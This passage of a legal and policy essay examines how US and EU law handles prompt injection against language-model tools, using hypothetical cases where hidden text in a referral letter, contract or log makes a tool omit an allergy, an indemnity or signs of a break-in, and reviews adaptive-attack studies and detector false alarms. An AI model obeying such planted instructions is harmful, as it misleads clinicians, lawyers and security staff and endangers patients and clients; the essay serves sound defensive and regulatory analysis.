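Audit rights are hard for small firms to use. A three-lawyer firm cannot audit a training process, and a large model company is unlikely to allow it. Permission to attack a test copy of the tool would be more useful. The firm should get that permission in writing, because the supplier's standard terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards.

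The law supports these requests unevenly. HIPAA requires a hospital's contractors to bind their subcontractors to the same duties to protect patient data, but it does not require notice of model changes. Under NIS2, organisations must consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers, which include the alert sorter's maker but not necessarily the company that supplies its model. For lawyers, asking about the model is part of making reasonable efforts to supervise a vendor.

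### An overnight update

Suppose a hospital assistant passes a test on Monday by ignoring instructions hidden in 50 letters. That night, the model company updates the model. On Tuesday, the assistant follows a hidden instruction and leaves out an allergy.

The update may not be the cause. An assistant that follows 2% of hidden instructions has a chance of passing this test of

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

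if the results are independent. It could easily pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday with no update at all. The maker should run a larger test on both versions, which it can do only if the supplier still offers the old one. With 1,000 letters, a rise from 2% to 6% would show up as about 60 failures instead of 20, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The model company may not notice, because it does not know the assistant's system prompt or the form of the hospital's letters. Its own tests could show that the new version resists attacks better on average. Innolitics has proposed that device makers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Adding hidden instructions to that test would be a small burden compared with an injury, but no rule discussed here requires anyone to run it nightly.

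| Tool | Who has to notice | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant, as a US medical device | The maker, through its vulnerability plan and supplier controls | FDA's guidance gives yearly testing as an example |
| Hospital assistant, not a device in the US | The hospital and its contractors, if the change threatens patient data | No product rule clearly covers a missing allergy |
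| Hospital assistant, as a high-risk device in the EU | The maker, through monitoring after sale; the hospital must also monitor its use once the AI Act's duties apply | Article 15 applies to such devices only from August 2028 |
| Contract reviewer | The law firm, as part of competent use and supervision | The firm may not know that the model changed |
| Alert sorter, installed in the EU | The maker, through regular testing from December 2027; customers covered by NIS2 must check that their security works | The hosted model may not count as part of the product |
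| Alert sorter, used only in a browser | Customers covered by NIS2 | They depend on the seller for notice |

The maker of the US device must also decide whether the change is significant enough to need a new FDA submission. In the EU, a change can require a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the original one and affects compliance with the AI Act. Model companies must keep their documentation for downstream providers up to date, but Article 53 of the Act does not expressly require them to warn those providers before an update.

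A hospital that uses an unregulated assistant is in the weakest position. The HIPAA Security Rule requires it to re-evaluate its safeguards when operational changes affect the security of patient data, so a new risk of leaks should prompt a review. But if a model update only causes the assistant to leave out allergies, the hospital may first learn about the change from a physician who opened the original record.

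## Telling users about weaknesses and reporting attacks

A hospital would depend less on a physician happening to open the record if the assistant's maker had described the tool's weaknesses before the sale and somebody had to report attacks afterwards. The law treats describing weaknesses and reporting attacks as separate duties, and it has other rules on telling patients and clients that a tool uses AI. A company can meet one duty and neglect the others. For example, it may tell users that its chatbot is AI, as EU law requires, without disclosing how easily outsiders can manipulate it.

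### What buyers learn before use

US law requires a prescription device's labelling to give practitioners enough information to use the device safely. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, FDA recommends that the labelling include all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. FDA gives the example of a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If the maker's own tests show that the hospital assistant sometimes follows hidden instructions, that is a more serious known limitation and also belongs in the labelling.

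The draft also suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limitations. FDA's sample card has entries for failure modes and cybersecurity risks. In FDA's completed example, for an imaginary heart-screening product, the card reports that the product finds 84% of cases, with a margin of error, but on cybersecurity it states only that the maker did tests and filed the documents. A hospital could learn from this card how often the product misses the disease without an attack, but not how often an attacker could make it miss.

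Another federal rule has required some disclosure about software that is not a device, but only until December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and funded the tool, its known risks and how its developer validated it. The descriptions had to be in plain language and cover out-of-scope uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The duty applied to tools that the records company itself supplied, so it would not have covered an assistant that a hospital bought separately.

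None of the 31 attributes was the result of an attack test, but a companion duty required developers to analyse and reduce risks to a tool's robustness, safety and security, and to publish a summary of how they did so. ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. GAO confirms the December 28 date for most of the rule.

ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in its health IT certification programme, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation*. The final rule removes only 14, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model card requirement for AI, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

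ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the real readers are a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. For attacks, the commenters have the better argument. A physician with ten minutes per patient can do little with an attack success rate, but a purchasing team can choose another product or keep letters from outside the hospital away from this one. FDA oversight also doesn't cover the many tools that are not medical devices. Still, the old rule never required attack results, so hospitals lose less from its repeal in this area than in others.

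The repeal comes as ONC hopes for more connections between language models and health records. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC looks forward to tools that combine its preferred health-data format with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to feed outside information to language models. Such tools could also expose the models to more text written by strangers.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to keep their own records of how often staff reverse an AI tool's output. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments shows why such records are useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised that to 84%, reversing more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital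 rights group, sued to get them. The list of attributes does not include attack test results, so a hospital that copies it should add them.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For a tool that reads referral letters, hidden text in the letters is a foreseeable circumstance. Article 15 requires the instructions to state only accuracy, so a hospital's right to learn about resistance to attack comes from Article 13.

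However, Article 13 expressly requires metrics only for accuracy. A provider could write that it had "tested the assistant against prompt injection" and argue that this was enough. The hospital would learn far more from being told how often the attacks succeeded, how many were attempted and what kind of document was used. The Omnibus also postponed Article 13, along with Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

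The alert sorter is usually not high-risk, but the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for installed products. From December 2027, their makers must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

### Telling patients and clients about AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus gave providers of older generative systems until December 2, 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. This extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on Article 50, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on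 the Digital Omnibus*.

Article 50 applies to an app that talks to patients about their insulin, but it does not require anyone to tell patients about the hospital assistant, because only staff interact with it. From December 2027, deployers must also inform people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them, which would include emergency triage software. A patient who knows that software summarised their file may mention their penicillin allergy without being asked. But neither duty requires anyone to explain that a stranger's letter could have changed the summary.

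American lawyers have no blanket duty to announce that they use AI. Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and to consult them about how to pursue the clients' aims. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 applies this rule to generative AI. A lawyer must disclose its use if the client asks or the terms of engagement require it. The lawyer must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, and may need the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into the tool.

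A law firm would therefore probably not have to tell its client that it used the contract reviewer to fix numbering, but it probably would if it relied on the tool to decide whether the client should accept an unlimited indemnity. A useful conversation would cover whether a lawyer also read the important clauses, because few clients can judge the risk of prompt injection themselves.

### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

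The vulnerability plan that US device makers file under section 524B must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In this process, the person who finds a weakness tells the maker privately and gives it time to respond before publishing. Section 524B does not require a report on every weakness found later.

A maker that corrects a medical device to reduce a risk to health must generally report the correction to FDA within ten working days. FDA's 2016 guidance on security after sale relaxes this rule for vulnerabilities that haven't caused death or serious harm. To qualify, the maker must tell customers within 30 days, reduce the risk to an acceptable level within 60, and belong to an organisation that shares security information. Sixty days is often enough to repair code, but for prompt injection the maker might have to meet the deadline by stopping the assistant from reading letters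 from outside.

The table lists the main reporting duties. It leaves out state breach laws and the largest model companies' separate duty to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models to the EU's AI Office.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reports, maker | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA |
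| US device reports, hospital | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days | The maker; also FDA for deaths |
| EU device reports, maker | An incident led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration in health | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | National device authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, maker | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | National response team and ENISA |
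| AI Act, Article 73, provider | An incident led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Market surveillance authority |
| NIS2, organisation using the tool | An incident caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report after a month | National response team or authority |
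| HIPAA, hospital | Somebody obtained, used or disclosed unprotected health data without permission, unless compromise is unlikely | 60 days; yearly to HHS for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | Patients and HHS; sometimes the media |
| EU data protection law, hospital or company | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority; people at high risk |

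The newest reporting duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that this duty began on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the act's product requirements. It covers products already on the market. Makers report through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They must also inform affected users. The European Union requires a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

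Under the act, the 14-day limit for the final report starts once a corrective or mitigating measure exists. Nobody may ever find a complete fix for prompt injection, so if only corrective measures counted, a maker could argue that its final report never falls due. Counting mitigating measures closes most of this gap. For example, the 14 days begin if the alert sorter's maker removes the tool's power to close alerts.

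The start date for Article 73's reporting duty is less clear. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, written before the Omnibus, expected the guidance on Article 73 to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus's wording postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. The reporting duty will therefore probably cover few systems until the classification rules apply in December 2027 and August 2028. Some reports will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus put that office in charge of most tools whose maker also built the underlying model.

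Lawyers report mainly to their clients. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 481 (2018), a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, meaning one that is reasonably likely to harm the client or would make a reasonable client consider leaving. Under the opinion, this duty does not extend to former clients. That matters for the hidden indemnity because the client pays some years after signing and may have changed law firms by then. In England, solicitors must be open with clients when things go wrong.

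### When no data leaks and nobody comes to harm

Suppose the hidden line in the referral letter works, but the physician opens the record, sees the allergy and prescribes a different drug. Which of these duties would the attack trigger?

If the assistant is a medical device in the US, its maker probably has to report the event as a malfunction, because a repeat could kill someone. FDA's regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to meet performance specifications, which include claims in the labelling. The assistant failed to summarise the record, which is what the maker sold it to do, so a maker that had warned about hidden instructions would have only a weak argument that the assistant performed as described. But hospitals need not report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the maker may never hear about this one.

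Unlike the AI Act, EU device law also covers the near miss, since the omission might have led to serious harm. In its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says reporting should let authorities act in time when incidents occur. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications and unexpected behaviour among the draft's examples of incidents or malfunctions. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and device law covers injuries.

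The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a vulnerability in somebody's system without permission, even if no harm resulted. The maker of an installed assistant that is not a medical device would therefore probably have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning about it. If the nurse's innocent note had caused the same omission, there would be no malicious actor and no exploited vulnerability to report. Medical device reporting treats the two cases alike because it depends on what the device did.

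The HIPAA breach rule would not require the hospital to notify anyone, because no outsider obtained its data. The outside clinic probably does have to notify its patients, since the intruder got into its computers. EU data protection law counts unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, so a lawyer could argue that a corrupted summary saved to the record qualifies. The case is uncertain, and the hospital could reply that a summary corrected within minutes put nobody at risk.

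At the American hospital whose assistant is not a device, none of the federal duties in the table would require anyone to report the near miss as an attack on the assistant. The hospital can report it voluntarily to an independent safety body, as the Joint Commission recommends, but it would first have to realise that an attack had occurred, and a busy physician is more likely to just correct the omission.

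### One incident in three sectors

In this table, an outside document contains a hidden instruction for AI tools to leave out one important fact: the allergy for the hospital assistant, the indemnity for the contract reviewer, and signs of a break-in for the alert sorter.

| | Hospital assistant | Contract reviewer | Alert sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must tell the buyer | US device: enough for safe use. EU high-risk device: tested level of cybersecurity, from August 2028 | Installed in the EU: circumstances creating significant cyber risks, from December 2027 | The same as for the contract reviewer |
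| Whether the person affected must learn about the AI | Generally not in the EU if only staff use it; some US states require it for some uses | The client, if they ask or if the output shapes a significant decision | No general duty |
| Somebody notices in time | Device: the maker probably reports it. US non-device: no federal duty | Installed in the EU: the maker probably reports within 24 hours. Lawyer: probably no duty | Installed in the EU: the maker probably reports within 24 hours. NIS2 customer: reports if serious damage was possible |
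| Nobody notices and harm follows | Device: the maker reports it, and in the US the hospital also reports | The lawyer tells the client if still acting for them | NIS2 customer: reports a significant break-in |
| The tool also sends out personal data | The hospital sends breach notices | The firm tells affected clients and follows breach law | The company follows breach law |

These duties barely overlap. The maker of the contract reviewer could have to alert a national response team within a day, but the lawyer who caught the hidden text has no clear duty to tell the client or the maker. If the lawyer doesn't tell the maker, the maker has nothing to report. The maker's contract with the law firm could solve this by requiring the firm to send the maker suspicious documents, with the client's secrets removed.

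### Why model weaknesses are hard to catalogue and patch

An entry in a software vulnerability database names a product, the affected versions and the flaw. Once the maker releases a patch, customers can check whether they have the fixed version. EchoLeak fitted this system because Microsoft could identify and change the product that leaked data.

A language model's tendency to follow instructions planted in a document is hard to record as a vulnerability entry. Software usually picks a model's next token partly at random, so the same planted text may work once and fail the next time. The result also depends on the system prompt, the filters and what the tool can do. If an attacker rewords a successful instruction, it is unclear whether that is a new vulnerability or another example of the old one. A useful entry would therefore have to describe the whole tool, the exact model version, the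 kind of document, how many attempts were made and how many succeeded.

With no faulty line of code to replace, a developer can only retrain the model or put controls around it, and it is hard to confirm that either has worked. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate *p* could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

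at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 failed attempts, an attack of that kind might still work 1% of the time. The maker would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and even that result would cover only wordings like the ones it tried.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

The argument for secrecy is stronger for language models than for most software. Publishing a software flaw after it has been patched mainly endangers customers who haven't updated. If a flaw in a language model can't be fully patched, publishing a working attack could endanger everyone who uses the tool, and perhaps users of other tools built on the same model.

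Reports to authorities carry some risk too. In 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would tempt spies and criminals. The final act lets a national response team delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces but does not remove the risk.

But secrecy protects users only if attackers don't already know about the weakness. Attackers have known about hidden instructions for years, while hospitals and law firms are less likely to know about them. A hospital that knows its assistant is vulnerable can screen incoming letters or display the allergy list separately. Outside researchers also need a safe way to report flaws like the one PromptArmor reported in vLex's legal research assistant.

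Coordinated disclosure can address most of the concern about attackers if buyers learn about the weakness but not the exact text that exploits it. The finder would give that text only to the toolmaker and, where the model is at fault, to the model company. Buyers would learn the kind of attack, the conditions under which it worked, its success rate and the precautions available. For example, a hospital could use the fact that an assistant followed 20 of 1,000 instructions hidden in referral letters, but an attacker would learn little from it. The finder and the companies should also agree on a publication date, because a toolmaker could otherwise delay forever by pointing out that no complete fix exists.

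Makers have a commercial reason to resist even this much disclosure. A company that reports that 2% of attacks on its model succeed may lose sales to a competitor that has never measured its own rate. Requiring every maker to publish results would remove that disadvantage if the tests were similar enough for buyers to compare the results.

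## Whether attack testing can serve as a legal standard

A law could require makers to attack their own tools, publish the results, or reach a pass mark before selling. Testing finds weaknesses, so requiring it makes sense. But a pass mark is justified only if tools that reach it are reasonably safe, and the evidence for that is poor.

### The argument for mandatory tests

The case for a legal duty runs roughly as follows:

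1. Attacks on language-model tools cause harm.
2. Makers can find the weaknesses by attacking their tools before sale.
3. The market rewards such testing too little.
4. The law should therefore require it.

The first premise goes a little beyond the evidence, because the known cases identify no injured patient or ruined client. But people do attempt these attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 web pages with instructions aimed at AI agents, and 32,187 of those pages carry instructions found on live websites. Under product law, nobody normally has to be hurt first, so a foreseeable injury is enough to justify looking for the weakness, though it is a weaker reason to require an expensive test for a tool that formats invoices.

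Few people dispute the part of the second premise about finding weaknesses. A toolmaker that can't fix the model it rents can still restrict what its tool does.

One objection to the third premise is that some companies already publish unflattering results. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against its Fable 5.1 model in coding tasks. But many of Anthropic's buyers have security teams, whereas a bad medical summary hurts a patient who never chose the tool. A hospital that can't tell a careful maker from a careless one also has no reason to pay the careful one more. The premise is less convincing for the alert sorter, whose buyers are security experts and bear much of the loss.

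Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. A mandatory test could cost more than other protections that work as well, or it could reassure buyers without making them safer. Whether it would have these problems depends on how much a test can show.

### What a clean result proves

By the 3/*n* bound for *n* independent failed attempts, a hospital assistant that ignores the hidden instructions in 300 letters may still follow up to 1% of such instructions. An attacker with 200 independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once with probability

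$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

So a tool could pass this test without a failure, and a persistent attacker could still break it most of the time. Limiting that attacker's chance of success to 5% would require a success rate per attempt below about 0.026%. To establish that, the maker would need to run nearly 12,000 attack attempts without one succeeding.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from failure, but neither assumption holds in practice. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were never broken. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The first attempt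 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with practically 100% under the formula.

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster and the formula exaggerates the danger to a typical target. Clustering also makes a test with no successful attacks weaker evidence of safety. If the maker's 300 letters contain 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, they may provide little more information than 30 independent attempts, in which case the upper bound is about 10%.

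An attacker who learns why one wording failed can choose a better one, so the chance of success rises with each try. Attackers also look for methods the maker didn't think of, and repeating the kinds of test a model has already passed doesn't show whether it would resist those methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

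### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates exceeded 90% once the attacks were adapted to each defence. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively found a successful attack for every case they were given. An automated attacker succeeded in 69% of a subset of those cases, so a rule that accepted an automated scan would miss weaknesses that people can find.

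Newer studies suggest the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested seven models as browser agents. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents built on a small open model.

| Study | Target | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | A model trained to resist prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
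| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| | Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A browser agent with the SnapGuard detector | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, on separate tests | 0.1% | 9.3%, or 56.9% with a stronger attacker |

The two columns are not always a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues tried each original attack once but allowed up to 64 attempts for the adapted version. At GPT-5.5's first-try rate, repetition alone could have raised the figure to at most about 27%, so adaptation must account for much of the rise to 65%. Zhang and colleagues retested each adapted page in three fresh runs, which is fairer. Their overall average of about 92% is less striking given that the same browser agent failed in 89% of runs with no defence. Some studies find smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks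 via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptation raised the average across defences on one small model from 21.7% to 41.8%.

For a legal standard, the rankings may matter more than the size of the gaps. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 1% on Chen and colleagues' fixed attacks, Kimi K2 would have passed and Claude Sonnet 5 would have failed, even though Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the seven models to fool with adaptive attacks.

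Test results also depend on how the maker assembles the product. Anthropic passes some of Fable 5.1's work to the older Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects a dangerous request. The stronger coding attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, with no successes among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have missed the weakness that customers face.

Anthropic thinks most real attackers are less capable than the one in its tests, which trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. This is a reasonable argument about an intruder who edits a referral letter and never sees the summary. It is less reassuring for the contract reviewer, because the other side's lawyers may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Practising on a different product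 might also work. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one model and tested them on two others, and the average success rates were between 84% and 95%.

Fixed tests still have a legal use. A maker whose tool obeys well-known hidden instructions has probably skipped basic precautions, so failing such a test is good evidence of carelessness, although passing it is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

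### Would two testers get the same number?

A pass mark also requires different testers to measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% score counted a request as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% score counted only one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

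Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. They often leave that decision to another model, which makes mistakes. If *p* is the true success rate, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake about the two systems.

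The problem is worse at the low success rates a pass mark would probably use. Suppose attacks on a tool truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate would be about 5.9%, of which about 5 percentage points would be miscounted failures. A tool that meets a 2% pass mark could therefore fail the test because of the judge's errors alone.

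Anthropic's results illustrate other ways in which numbers shift:

- Its outside tester, Gray Swan, found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact let the models reason before answering.
- Opus 5 had a 4.8% success rate after 15 attempts in the September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0%, apparently from a smaller version of the same benchmark.
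- Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older coding attacker (2.7% against 9.3%) but less robust against the newer one (91% against 57%).

Measurement is still possible. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success, the attacker's goals and the test conditions before collecting data. For the hospital assistant, a rule might count an attack as successful if the summary omits or changes a fact that would alter treatment. It might assume an attacker who can send ten letters and never sees the result. It would also have to state whether the score is the share of letters that succeed or the share of attackers who succeed at least once. None of these studies measures how closely two independent teams' results would agree for the same tool, and a regulator would need to know that before imposing fines based on small differences in scores.

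A pass mark would also influence what makers build. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own attack pages and cut the attackers' success rate from about 90% to zero. The detector then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups in one kind of agent and 77% in the other. A maker could meet a strict pass mark this way and sell an unusable tool, unless the test also penalised over-refusal, as element S.2 in FDA's discussion paper would.

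### What else the law could require

Limits on what a tool can read or do don't depend on predicting the attacker's wording. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine defensive set-ups under more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is probably because a program can search for a known password, which is easier than detecting a misleading description of an indemnity.

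Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much this limitation matters. Adapted attacks that only had to change GPT-5.5's answer succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 29% for attacks that had to make it change something, such as a file. Restricting a tool's powers mainly helps against the second kind of attack, but the hospital assistant and the contract reviewer do their damage through their answers.

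A broader option is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) sketch two assurance cases with the AI Act in mind. They expect some attacks to succeed, so each case has to explain how the rest of the system handles them. It also has to record findings that would undermine a claim, called "defeaters". Their definition of an attack includes innocent input that produces an unintended result, so it would cover both the nurse's note about the allergy list and the intruder's hidden line.

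The maker of the hospital assistant might claim that no hidden instruction can keep a recorded allergy from the physician. Its evidence could be that an ordinary program copies the allergy list into every summary, whatever the model writes. A defeater would be an allergy that appears in the outside clinic's letter but not on the hospital's list. The maker would then have to add a control or narrow the claim. It could not have located this gap from an attack success rate alone.

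The drawback of an assurance case is that the maker writes it and can leave out the awkward parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concerns misaligned models and not prompt injection, contains a section on limitations and eight numbered claims, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Every assurance case depends on a claim like that, and only an expert can challenge it properly. Momcilovic and colleagues offer worked examples but no evidence that tools with assurance cases suffer fewer successful attacks.

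Independent evaluators could supply that expertise and stop a maker from choosing whichever test gives it the best results. Public contests could add variety, since a few hundred strangers will try things that one firm's staff would not. NIST calls such contests "a unique way to assess" security under pressure from attackers. But evaluators also make errors, as Gray Swan's mislabelled runs show, and their tests have the same statistical limits. Smaller toolmakers may also struggle to pay for independent evaluation.

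Monitoring a model in use can reveal attacks that nobody anticipated, though false alarms limit its usefulness. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless web pages in their original format. If it performed equally well on referral letters, a hospital receiving 10,000 letters, one of them hostile, would have to check about 135 false alarms for a chance of catching the hostile one. GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector with no special training, would produce about 1,400 false alarms. Screening is still worthwhile because a model may obey an instruction that it can recognise as an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to check it.

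Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the maker, who knows the product best, and makes it pay damages if it chooses badly. This works only if victims of an attack know about it, and a summary that omits an allergy because of an attack looks just like one that omits it by mistake. A small toolmaker may also have no money to pay the damages. Attack tests would matter in lawsuits even if no statute required them, because a court deciding whether a maker was careless will want to know what a careful maker would have tried.

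### General duties or specific mandates

Some people think the law's existing general duties to make safe products and take reasonable care are enough. The history of AI rules gives them a good argument. FDA's January 2025 draft left prompt injection off its list of AI threats, so a binding list written at the same time would have led makers to test for the wrong things. Section 524B names no attacks, but it probably still covers a hidden line in a referral letter. A general duty also covers the nurse's note, adjusts to a product's price, and becomes stricter as defences improve. On this view, Article 15 will still be useful in ten years because "appropriate" is vague.

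The opposing view is that companies spend money on what the law names. Neither the American Bar Association's ethics opinion nor the Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals mentions prompt injection, so a lawyer or hospital could follow the advice and never ask about it. A security manager can justify a budget for adversarial testing much more easily with a rule that requires it than with a duty of care that no court has yet applied to a language model. General duties can also be enforced only if somebody notices the breach, which is hard when the attack leaves no trace.

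Specific rules mostly fail when they rely on lists of threats and fixed scores, which go out of date, while general duties mostly fail when people don't think to look for weaknesses. A rule could require makers to attack the finished tool with testers who adapt to its defences, repeat the exercise when the model changes, and report the results in a common form. It would not need to name the attacks or set a pass mark. The general duty would still govern whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The best objection to such a rule is its cost to small makers, but limiting the rule to tools that read strangers' documents and can cause serious harm would meet much of that objection.

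This is a judgement about incentives, and better evidence could overturn it. The FDA could count how many makers of language-model devices already include hidden instructions in their threat models. If most do so without a rule that names prompt injection, general duties work better than their critics believe.

The AI Act will allow another comparison, because Article 15 will apply to judges' research tools from December 2027 but not to similar tools that lawyers use for their clients. An independent team could run the same adaptive attacks on both groups before and after that date. If only the judges' tools improve, the requirement is probably the cause. If both groups improve equally, better models or customer pressure would be a more likely cause. This would still only compare a generally worded requirement with no product rule. A fair trial of specific mandates would need one regulator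 to require adaptive testing and another to rely on a general duty for the same kind of tool.

Regulators also need to know whether test results predict real incidents. A pass mark would be easier to defend if tools with low attack success rates in adaptive tests also suffered fewer successful attacks in hospitals and law firms. Checking this would take years of incident reports with the original documents attached.
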